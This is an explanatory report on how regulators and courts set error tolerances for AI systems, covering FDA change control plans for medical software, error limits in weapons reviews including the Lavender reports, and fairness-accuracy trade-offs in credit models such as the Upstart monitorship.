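Developers can update machine learning software far more often than they can go through a new review. The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer submits the plan with the device and, once the FDA has authorized both, can make the changes it describes without a new application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan contain:

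- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance covers all three of the FDA's main routes to market. The agency has already authorized plans in each, according to Healthcare Dive.

The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria before it knows how the updated model will perform. One of the FDA's examples, as the device design company StarFish Medical describes it, is software that monitors intensive care patients for signs of instability. The manufacturer may retrain it to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a preset non-inferiority margin. If the new model fails, the manufacturer can't loosen the margin and release it anyway. In the 2024 edition of its guidance, the FDA says that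 a change made outside the plan's methods and specifications will probably need a new application.

A plan should also require the manufacturer to compare every update with the original version, because small losses can add up if it compares each update only with the previous one. US law similarly requires a manufacturer that uses another device as its predicate to compare its own product with the version the FDA reviewed, before any changes under that device's plan. This prevents a competitor from benefiting from an update that made the predicate worse, but it also means the competitor doesn't have to match improvements. If a device had a sensitivity of 87% when the FDA cleared it and has since reached 93% under its plan, a competitor still has to match only 87%. That changes once the FDA clears the improved version in a later application, because that version can then serve as a predicate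 too.

The 2024 guidance allows software to update itself, though the FDA suggests that manufacturers limit how far such updates can go. The FDA also recommends that labels tell users about the plan and that public summaries include the performance an update must reach. If manufacturers follow this advice, doctors will be able to see the tolerance for each change, which they could not do for IDx-DR version 2.3.

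### Monitoring devices in use

Change plans cover updates, but software can also become less accurate without one, for instance when a clinic starts seeing different patients. The FDA's rules for retinal software require evidence before sale and a protocol for changes. They don't require the manufacturer to keep measuring sensitivity afterwards. Manufacturers must report adverse events, but a missed case of retinopathy may not be noticed for years, and by then nobody may connect it to the software.

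Retinal screening is easier to check than skin cancer screening, because an expert can re-read a stored photograph without doing a biopsy. Suppose expert readers review the images of 500 randomly chosen patients whom IDx-DR cleared at a clinic. At the rates in the trial, they would find disease in about 21 patients. If sensitivity had fallen to 75%, they would find it in about 40, a difference too large to attribute to chance. A check like this costs far less than a new trial, and a regulator could require it every year.

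In January 2025 the FDA published broader draft guidance on managing AI devices over their whole lifecycle, according to Ketryx's *A Complete Guide to the FDA’s AI/ML Guidance for Medical Devices*. In September 2025 the agency asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Lång and colleagues also consider monitoring necessary for any hospital that adopts AI for breast screening.

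Generative AI, which produces text or images, is harder to fit into this system. The FDA's digital health advisory committee discussed such devices in November 2024 and considered their use in mental health a year later. IDx-DR can give only three answers (disease, no disease, or image quality too poor), so testers can count its mistakes. A chatbot that advises patients might leave out a warning, invent a symptom or give good advice too late, and it might answer the same question differently the next day. A single error rate would treat these as equally bad. Testers would have to decide which errors matter and set a separate limit for each, with the lowest for dangerous advice.

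### Have the thresholds risen as devices improved?

The FDA's later decisions on retinal software suggest that its tolerances have not tightened. In 2020, the agency cleared Eyenuk's EyeArt as equivalent to IDx-DR. According to the FDA's summary on Innolitics, EyeArt's sensitivity for more than mild retinopathy was between 92.9% and 100% in different groups of patients. Two years later, the FDA cleared IDx-DR version 2.3 with a sensitivity of 87.7%. Its maker had used an earlier version of IDx-DR as the predicate, so EyeArt's higher sensitivity did not affect the comparison.

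There are good reasons not to raise the threshold to the best score so far. The highest published score is sometimes a lucky result. EyeArt's 100% sensitivity came from 11 diseased eyes, and its lower confidence bound was 74.1%. In its largest group, it detected 92 of 99 diseased eyes but had a specificity of 85.6%, lower than IDx-DR's, so part of its advantage may come from flagging more people. The two trials also used different cameras and patients, and Eyenuk counted eyes while IDx counted people.

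But a threshold that never rises becomes less useful as devices improve. When IDx-DR appeared, the alternative for many patients was no screening. If a clinic can now choose between several devices, one that misses an extra 5% of cases harms patients when it replaces a better one. The FDA could test all retinal devices on the same secret set of images and review the threshold every few years. Manufacturers would then face a higher standard only after several products had met it.

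A tolerance based on current care becomes stricter as care improves, without anyone having to revise it. If Sweden adopts AI-supported reading, the next system will be compared with a rate of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women instead of 1.76. But with the same 20% margin, it could pass with a true rate as high as 1.86, which is worse than the 1.76 for the two radiologists whom AI replaced.

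## Do weapons reviews set an acceptable error rate?

Weapons reviews have no general error limit equivalent to the sensitivity target that IDx-DR had to meet. International law requires governments to check that a new weapon is legal, and the US Department of Defense has extra rules for weapons that choose their own targets, but neither sets a maximum error rate.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that added to the Geneva Conventions, requires countries that have joined it to review any new weapon they develop or acquire. They must determine whether using the weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, describes this as one of the few rules of the law of war that apply in peacetime as well as wartime. According to *Legal Review of New Weapons*, a factsheet from the International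 Committee of the Red Cross, some countries outside the treaty, including the United States, also review their weapons.

Reviewers apply several principles that bear on error. Under the principle of distinction, attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects, and must treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. A weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military target is unlawful everywhere. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to call off the attack if it turns out not to be.

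None of these rules sets a numerical limit on errors. Article 36 doesn't specify how to carry out a review, as the ICRC points out in its 2006 guide for governments. The guide tells reviewers to consider a weapon's accuracy and failure rate but doesn't set a maximum failure rate. A single limit would be hard to justify, because the same weapon can be lawful in one place and unlawful in another. A missile that mistakes one truck in 20 for a tank might be acceptable in an empty desert but not on a busy highway.

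The law of war sets maximum error rates for some simpler devices. Under a 1996 protocol on land mines, at most 10% of anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and at most one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. Testers can count these mechanical failures on a firing range, but it is harder to test how often a weapon would mistake a civilian for a soldier, because that depends on who is present and what they are doing.

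### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on by a person, it can choose and attack targets without further human input. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that the directive does not ban such weapons or require a "human in the loop".

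Developers must instead design weapons so that the people using them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force. That phrase has no agreed definition. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the United States told the UN in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment changes with the environment.

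The directive is more specific about testing. Developers must test hardware and software in realistic conditions, including against enemies who adapt. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request operator input. Developers must also test later software changes, and someone must monitor whether the battlefield has changed enough to require new tests.

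Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, are exempt, as are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against threats such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". According to Breaking Defense, the Pentagon said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Human Rights Watch (2023) wants the Pentagon to limit waivers and make its reviews transparent.

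The directive comes closest to setting an error tolerance in its glossary. Developers must "minimize" failures, which the glossary defines as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", rather than to the lowest possible rate. The Pentagon has not specified which levels are acceptable, but it has a good reason not to demand the lowest possible risk, since that would require a weapon that never fired.

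Even the definition of an error depends on that missing judgement. An unintended engagement is an attack on people or objects that the commander did not mean to target, and the term includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage". A tester would need to know how much collateral damage was acceptable before counting unintended engagements.

The directive requires stronger evidence when an unintended engagement would do more harm, which is the reasoning Rudner applied to drugs and belt buckles. It also requires the Pentagon's research chief to oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". It doesn't set any such thresholds, though individual weapons programs may have their own.

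### Has the directive changed since 2023?

The Pentagon did not revise the directive in 2025. In June 2026, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gave 2023 as the year of the last update. On June 5, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new version within 90 days, by September 3, followed by yearly reviews. Nearly two weeks after that deadline, Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still cited the 2023 directive as the Pentagon's policy.

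Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), worried by the order, wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited human judgement. A Senate committee has meanwhile proposed writing much of the current policy into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's draft defense bill would make the existing review a legal requirement, set criteria for testing, and create a database of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

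The database could matter more than the wording of the review, because nobody can derive an error limit for autonomous weapons from an accident rate, as aviation regulators did for their one-in-a-billion limit, without a record of what has gone wrong. But the bill makes the Pentagon's testing office responsible for checking reliability, and this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

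In October 2026, a congressional watchdog found that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons, don't always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

### The 1% rule for cluster munitions

The Pentagon has set a numerical limit on failures for another kind of weapon, cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. Bomblets that don't explode can kill civilians years later. In 2008, Defense Secretary Robert Gates signed a memo requiring that, after 2018, more than 99% of the bomblets in a cluster bomb detonate, as Fox News reported at the time in *Pentagon to Change Cluster Bomb Policy Amid Pressure*.

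Testers can check this by firing the munitions on a test range and counting the duds. A test of 1,000 bomblets can show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1% only if there are four duds or fewer. Making the range resemble a battlefield is harder. The Gates memo applied the limit across all the environments where the military intended to use a weapon, but it counted only bomblets that had armed.

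Failure rates depend heavily on conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2017) reports that some manufacturers claimed failure rates of 2% to 5%, while mine clearance specialists often found rates of 10% to 30%. Bomblets fail more often when they are old, land in mud or catch in trees. A test with new bomblets on hard, flat ground would therefore underestimate the failure rate, just as IDx-DR scored higher in the laboratory than in the clinic.

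A 1% limit can also allow many duds. One type of American rocket carried 644 bomblets, and a launcher could fire 12 rockets at a time. If 1% of the bomblets failed, a full salvo would leave about 77 on the ground, compared with about 770 at a 10% failure rate. The rule limited the share of duds but not how many rockets a commander could fire, or how close to a village.

Still, the limit would have had a large effect. Human Rights Watch (2017) says the policy required the military to remove all but a tiny fraction of its cluster munitions from active stocks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reversing Course, DoD Will Retain Cluster Munitions* quotes a description of the 1% requirement as "unwaiverable", meaning that nobody could grant an exception.

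In November 2017, a year before the deadline, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan replaced the policy. The new policy let the military keep its existing cluster munitions until it had enhanced and more reliable ones, and set no new deadline. It kept the 1% dud rate standard but allowed commanders to use weapons that failed it in extreme situations to meet immediate needs. An analyst at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments said that keeping the original deadline would have caused a "self-imposed capability gap".

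Both sides of the argument about numerical limits can use this history. Because the Pentagon had published a number and a date, everyone could see that it had relaxed its standard. That would have been much harder to notice if the standard had been a phrase like "acceptable levels". But the Pentagon did not keep to the number once meeting it meant giving up weapons that commanders wanted, and because the limit was its own policy, one official could change it with a memo.

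### The reports about Lavender

The best-known error rate for military AI comes from an April 2024 report by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet. Abraham reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects, and that the army approved its wide use after checking a sample of several hundred. About 90% of the people in the sample were linked to Hamas or Islamic Jihad, so the army knew that about 10% were not.

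The officers said the human check that followed often took about 20 seconds and mainly confirmed that the target was a man. They also said that early in the war the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant.

The Israeli military denied that it uses an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law. The military has not published the sample, so outsiders can't check the 10% figure or how officers used the system.

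If the officers are right, the 10% is the share of flagged people who should not have been flagged. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 would have been flagged wrongly. The figure does not measure how many militants Lavender missed. It also depends on the decision threshold, and one officer told Abraham that the army kept changing it.

The training labels are another problem. One source said that the term "Hamas operative" was applied loosely in the training data, which included civil defense workers. A system can match such labels perfectly and still pick out people the law protects.

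### Why the error rate doesn't settle whether an attack is lawful

How analysts check the people a system flags can matter more than the system's error rate. Suppose software flags 1,000 people as fighters, but 100 of them are civilians. If analysts make a serious attempt to verify the targets by investigating each case, they might remove 80 of the civilians, along with 50 real fighters. Of the 870 people left, 20 would be civilians, or 2.3%. If the analysts instead make no serious attempt at verification and remove only the women, who are 10 of the 100 civilians, 90 of the remaining 990 people would be civilians, or 9.1%.

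A human signature is weak evidence of control. At a congressional hearing that Oliverio covered in September 2026, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." A person supervising several systems may not have the time or information to challenge a recommendation.

Correct identification alone doesn't make an attack lawful. If 100 strikes in open country had a 10% error rate and no bystanders, they would kill 10 civilians. Another 100 strikes, all on correctly identified fighters at home, would kill 500 civilians if each fighter were with five civilian relatives. Some or all of the strikes in the second set could be disproportionate, even though none involved an identification error.

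A commander who takes every feasible precaution and reasonably believes that a target is military can kill a civilian without breaking the law. Lawyers judge each attack separately, by what the commander knew or should have known at the time. An average error rate of 10% may include some attacks where the evidence was overwhelming and others where it was little better than a guess, and the law requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt.

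Error rates are still relevant. A commander who knows that a system is wrong one time in ten, and attacks relying only on its output, will find it hard to argue that he did everything feasible to verify the target. A high error rate is therefore strong evidence that a system needs more checking. A particular attack can still be unlawful even if the system's error rate is low.

Software like Lavender may also fall outside the reviews that would examine its error rate. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator selects the targets, even when software suggested them, and semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. That would close a large gap in review, since a mistake in a target list can lead to many strikes with many different weapons.

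### Should there be a numerical limit?

People who want measurable limits argue that words like "appropriate" allow an army to approve almost anything. With a numerical limit, reviewers can reject a weapon that exceeds it, and outsiders can notice if the army later relaxes it. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed letting militaries use autonomous weapons that follow the law of war better than human soldiers do. Soldiers make mistakes out of fear, anger and exhaustion, so a machine could be far from perfect and still save civilian lives. But to apply this standard, armies would need to know how often soldiers misidentify targets, and they rarely have good records of that.

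The US government has preferred to judge weapons case by case. Its best argument is that conditions vary too much for a single acceptable error rate. A system that defends a ship at sea against missiles can safely make mistakes that would be terrible in a city. Weapons also face enemies who try to cause errors, which medical software normally doesn't. Directive 3000.09 counts decoys, jamming and spoofing as causes of failure. An error rate of 1% on the test range could become 30% once the enemy learned what made the software fail.

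One answer, as with high-risk AI in the EU, is to set separate limits for particular uses. A review could require that a ship's defense system mistake no more than a stated share of civilian aircraft for missiles under specified kinds of jamming. The limit would apply only to those conditions, and the commander would still have to judge each attack. Testers could not run enough trials to confirm a limit on very rare errors, so the review would also have to restrict where and how long the weapon could operate.

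A third group thinks that no error rate, however low, could justify letting a machine decide to kill. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that such a decision might be wrong even if machines could follow the law, because a person should weigh the value of the life at stake. The ICRC has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly for ethical reasons.

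Critics reply that a dead civilian is no better off if a tired soldier made the error, and that refusing a more accurate weapon means accepting more deaths. Supporters of a ban can accept that consequence, as people do when they reject torture even where it might work. They can also question whether refusing the weapon would lead to more deaths, since cheap autonomous weapons may lead armies to attack more often, and a weapon with half the error rate kills as many civilians by mistake if it is used twice as often.

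### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that includes the protocol on mines. The UN wanted a legally binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. In July 2026, Just Security judged that the talks had made modest progress but not met their core goals, partly because countries disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. A group of government experts had until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to settle the elements of an agreement. The convention requires consensus, so a single country can block a new protocol.

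The experts' 2025 drafts relied on "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and gave no failure rate. A treaty based on them would leave each government to decide how much error is acceptable, as Article 36 does now.

### What Anthropic and the Pentagon said about reliability

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI model Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defense, but that current frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

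The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement. But it insisted on being able to use Claude for all lawful purposes, without a supplier's restrictions. In June the Pentagon told NOTUS that the operator and the chain of command are responsible, not the software.

The government also took reliability to mean that a supplier could not take the system away. The June memorandum defines reliability as the ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions". It also tells agencies to make sure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on. Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, discuss the memorandum's requirement to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use, which many people see as a response to Anthropic.

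The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026 by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a California court had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

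Both concerns are reasonable, because a model that misidentifies targets is dangerous and so is one that stops working in the middle of a battle. But neither Amodei nor the Pentagon said what error rate would be acceptable. Without a figure for a particular task, such as how often a model may mistake an ambulance for a military truck, no test could have shown which of them was right about Claude.

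## How much accuracy may a lender give up for a fairer credit model?

A credit model estimates how likely an applicant is to default, or fail to repay a loan. Lenders often score these models on how well they rank people by risk. One common score is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Another is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (KS), the largest gap at any decision threshold between the share of defaulters rejected and the share of repayers rejected. If the gap is largest at a threshold that rejects 70% of defaulters and 20% of repayers, the KS is 0.5.

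To turn the ranking into approvals, the lender must pick a decision threshold. Suppose a default costs the lender $4,500 and a repaid loan earns it $500. The lender should then reject anyone whose chance of default is above 500 / (500 + 4,500), or 10%, by the same formula used to set the skin clinic's referral threshold.

### Many models with almost the same score

Two models can be equally accurate and still approve different people. In this invented example, 200 Black and 800 white people apply for loans.

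| | Black applicants approved | White applicants approved | Total approved | Ratio of approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 120 (60%) | 640 (80%) | 760 | 0.75 |
| Model Y | 140 (70%) | 620 (77.5%) | 760 | 0.90 |

Model Y approves 20 Black applicants whom model X rejects, and rejects 20 white applicants whom X approves. If equally many people in each set of 20 would default, the two models make the same number of mistakes and the lender has no financial reason to prefer X.

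Researchers call the collection of near-best models the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. If L(f) is the error of model f and f* is the most accurate model available, the set contains every model for which

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

The tolerance ε is the most accuracy the lender will give up for a fairer model. If ε is zero, the lender will accept a fairer model only if it is as accurate as the most accurate one. With a larger ε, the lender can choose from more models, including some that are less accurate. The non-inferiority margin in a medical trial similarly limits how much worse a new treatment may be than the existing one.

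According to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a model drawn at random from the set may be much more discriminatory than the fairest one, so the lender has to search for the model with the smallest disparities. As with the developer who maximized specificity, a thorough search may lead to a model that gives up the full ε of accuracy, so ε has to be a loss the lender could accept.

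### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

US law forbids lenders to base decisions on race and certain other characteristics, which lawyers call disparate treatment. A neutral-looking policy that puts one group at a disadvantage has a disparate impact. Where the law covers disparate impact, courts traditionally ask three questions:

1. Does the model disadvantage a protected group?
2. Does it serve a legitimate business need?
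3. Is there a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a model that serves the same need with smaller disparities between groups?

Legal texts differ on how much accuracy a lender may give up for a fairer credit model. Some courts have said that a fairer alternative must be "equally effective". A manual for bank examiners uses the phrase "approximately equally effective". In 2013, the US housing department declined to require equal effectiveness. According to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), courts have also found that an alternative may involve some administrative costs.

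The first question also needs a tolerance, and many people use the four-fifths rule from employment. Under federal guidelines from 1978, if an employer selects one group at less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. Lenders calculate the same ratio for loan approvals and call it the adverse impact ratio. Model X fails the rule with a ratio of 0.75, while Model Y passes.

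The four-fifths rule does not account for how many people applied. A small lender that approves four of five white applicants and three of five Black applicants fails, but would pass if it approved one more Black applicant. A large lender that approves 80% of white applicants and 65% of its 100,000 Black applicants passes, even though approving Black applicants at the same 80% rate would have meant 15,000 more loans.

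The result also depends on whether the lender counts approvals or denials. If it approves 98% of white applicants and 90% of Black applicants, the ratio of approval rates is a comfortable 0.92, but Black applicants are five times as likely to be turned down. A lender can also raise its ratio by advertising only to people who will probably qualify, without making any more loans to the disadvantaged group.

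Computer scientists gave the four-fifths rule more authority than it has in law. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) defined disparate impact by it. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) argues that the rule's ratio isn't an appropriate statistical test for the first of the three questions. Passing or failing the rule also doesn't settle whether a lender has a good business reason for its model or has ignored a fairer alternative.

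### The Upstart monitorship

The most detailed public dispute about ε involved Upstart, a company whose AI model approves and prices consumer loans for banks and investors. The model uses unusual data, including where applicants went to college. In February 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, reported that people who had attended colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more than similar applicants. Upstart disputed this. That December, Upstart, the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund appointed a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, as an independent monitor. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the firm's final report, describes this history.

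Before the testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admissions test scores. It grouped them by graduates' incomes instead, with an adjustment that made minority-serving colleges equal to the others on average.

The monitor found no evidence that any single variable was a proxy for race. But the approval rate for Black applicants was less than 90% of the rate for white applicants. The monitor had chosen the 90% threshold as a stricter version of the four-fifths rule, and also required the gap to be statistically significant. It considered the gap a reason to look for a fairer model but not proof of a violation, since it often saw such gaps in other credit models.

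Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the third of four reports, describes the search for a fairer version of the model. The monitor's team trained many versions with different variables and settings. They measured accuracy with Upstart's own Error Metric, which covers both default and early repayment. A lower score is better, and the formula is confidential.

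Upstart calculates the score by cross-validation. It divides its past loans into equal parts, trains the model on all but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this until it has tested the model on every part. With five parts, the monitor estimated that the average had a standard error of 10 points, so if Upstart repeated the exercise on different data, the average would fall within 10 points of the original about 68% of the time and within 20 points about 95% of the time.

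The monitor proposed treating an alternative model as comparable if its average error was no more than 10 points worse than the current model's. It argued that Upstart, by using its current model, had already accepted performance anywhere in that range, so it had little basis to object to another model that was likely to perform within it. The monitor thought 20 points could be justified, but chose 10 because it would be harder to dispute.

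Two alternatives stood out.

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in average error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Within the 10-point band? | Yes | No |
| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Their expected annual return | −0.45 percentage points | −1.27 percentage points |

Model 4 would have raised every group's approval ratio to at least 0.90, but it was outside the band. The monitor said it would probably have recommended Model 2. By then Upstart had updated its model, so the monitor recommended the 10-point method for future versions instead. The public report doesn't include how much Model 2 improved the approval ratio for Black applicants, so outsiders can't weigh that gain against the loss of accuracy.

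### Was the loss of accuracy real?

The monitor's best evidence that small losses in accuracy don't matter came from a test on later loans. The team trained a baseline model and a fairer one on loans from before December 2018. The fairer model was 8.9 points worse than the baseline on other loans from the same years, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, where it beat the baseline in two of five subsets.

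This suggests that an advantage on old data can nearly disappear once conditions change. But the test covered only one later quarter and used a simplified version of Upstart's model. The data the team used to choose which variables to remove also included the later loans, and this may have affected the result.

A second check covered only predictions of default. Model 2 predicted default as well as Upstart's model did, so its extra error apparently came from predicting early repayment, which costs investors interest. Model 4 missed more of the defaulters.

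Upstart's case was mainly commercial. Banks and investors supply its money, and they choose it for the accuracy of its predictions. Upstart would have gained from Model 2 because it earns a fee on every accepted loan. But its partners' expected profit would have fallen by 3.6%, and they could have taken their money elsewhere. In American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?*, Upstart's head of public policy, Nat Hoopes, added that bank regulators had given no sign that they were comfortable with less accurate default predictions. He recalled the subprime mortgage crisis, when lenders cared more about volume than about whether people could repay.

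The monitor replied that the profit estimate assumed the predictions of Upstart's existing model were correct. All three models predicted too many defaults, and nobody knew whether the applicants Upstart rejected would have repaid their loans. These are good reasons to doubt the exact 3.6% figure, but they don't show that the loss would have been zero.

Upstart usually updated its model only if the new version improved the average by at least one point, because updates cost money. It was therefore willing to ignore smaller differences, but Model 2's loss was almost five times that threshold.

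### Two tests that give opposite answers

Upstart and the monitor measured the uncertainty of different things. The monitor looked at how much the current model's score might vary. Upstart tested both models on the same data and measured the uncertainty of the difference between them. In this invented example, a lender tests its current model and a fairer one on the same five parts of its data.

| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Part 5 | Average |
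|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model's error | 470 | 490 | 500 | 510 | 530 | 500 |
| Fairer model's error | 475 | 493 | 505 | 513 | 534 | 504 |
| Difference | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The fairer model fails a rule that allows no loss of accuracy. Its error is higher on every part of the data, and differences this consistent are very unlikely to be due to chance. However, it passes the monitor's rule, which accepts an average error within one standard error of the current model's. The current model's error averages 500, with a standard error of 10 because its error varies widely between parts with easier and harder cases. The fairer model's average of 504 is within the accepted range of 490 to 510.

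The fairer model is about four points worse, and that loss is small compared with the variation from one set of loans to another. Neither calculation shows whether the loss is acceptable.

The band also has a serious weakness. It gets wider when there is less data, even though each extra point of error does the same damage. A standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. If the 10-point band came from 100,000 loans, a test on 4,000 would give a band of 50 points, and a model that was truly 40 points worse could pass. A test on 2.5 million loans would give a band of two points, and the model that was four points worse would fail.

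The width of the band depends on how many test results are used. Upstart normally used at least 15 rather than five, and by the monitor's figures, 15 would have shrunk the band to about five points. Model 2, at 4.8 points, would only just have passed. The monitor considered that band too narrow because the test results were not independent of one another.

A lender could combine the two approaches by first choosing ε based on the loss it can afford, then requiring the whole confidence interval for the difference to be below ε. In the example, the 95% interval runs from about 2.8 to 5.2 points, so the fairer model would pass if ε were 10 and narrowly fail if it were 5. A small test would now count against the fairer model because the interval would be wider, so a regulator would have to insist on enough data. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) proposes a related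 test with separate margins for accuracy and fairness, and warns that failing to prove an improvement may mean only that the data were too weak.

### Why the parties could not agree

According to the final report, from March 2024, Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, including the 0.90 trigger for starting a search, but not the band. Neither side persuaded the other, and no court had ruled on a comparable case. The monitor could only make recommendations, and it accepted that a court might side with Upstart.

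The monitor's strongest argument was that a lender with a no-loss rule will rarely if ever adopt a fairer model. Developers have already tuned the current model to do as well as possible on the chosen score, so almost any alternative will do slightly worse. The monitor warned that even elaborate testing could then become "window-dressing".

Upstart answered that its search method could substantially reduce disparities without giving up accuracy. The method trains a second model to detect disparities in the first and feeds the results back. The monitor did not verify the claim. Because of the method's cost, Upstart planned to use it to reduce disparate impact only when the approval ratio fell below 0.80, and to use an older method for ratios between 0.80 and 0.90.

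A public statement about a model's fairness can omit the tolerance behind it. In a joint press release, Upstart and the two advocacy groups announced that the monitor "did not find pricing disparities" (Upstart, 2024). According to the final report, Black, Hispanic and female applicants did face some differences in interest rates, but these were below the monitor's threshold for practical significance.

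### What other lenders accept

Upstart's position was strict but not unusual. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how US lenders test for discrimination. A few described building thousands of candidate models and picking the fairest one that performed within 1% to 2% of the best. Most firms simply removed one variable at a time and retrained the model. Some modelers refused any loss of performance, and one interviewee had heard them argue that a difference of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful.

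Another interviewee described a current model with a KS of 0.50 and alternatives at 0.40, 0.48 and 0.49. The modelers would accept none of the alternatives. A 2% tolerance would set the minimum KS at 0.49, so only the 0.49 model would pass. The 5% tolerance that the Upstart monitor had seen at some institutions would lower the minimum to 0.475, so the 0.48 model would pass too.

Interviewees also pointed out that some lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, yet reject a fairer model for a smaller loss. If a 5% decline is too small to justify rebuilding a model, it is hard to see why a 1% decline should rule out a fairer one. A lender could reply that it tolerates drift because retraining is expensive, whereas it would be choosing the loss from a fairer model. But that reply only works if the fairer model reduces performance by more than the lender already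 accepts for convenience.

In most of these firms, the business side made the final decision, and the fair lending team could only advise. Several interviewees wanted regulators to set a numerical limit. Experts who spoke to American Banker feared that lenders would game it, another case of Goodhart's law. A published ε would at least stop each lender from setting its own limit after seeing which models it would have to adopt.

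### US law in 2026

Federal regulators have moved away from holding lenders liable for disparate impact. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. Since 1977, the regulation had included a statement that Congress intended an "effects test", meaning liability for disparate impact. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the test and declared that the act does not authorize such liability, effective July 21, 2026.

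The CFPB argues that the act's text doesn't mention effects, unlike other laws under which the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims. The old rule relied instead on congressional reports, but those reports are fairly clear. A 1976 Senate report said courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives.

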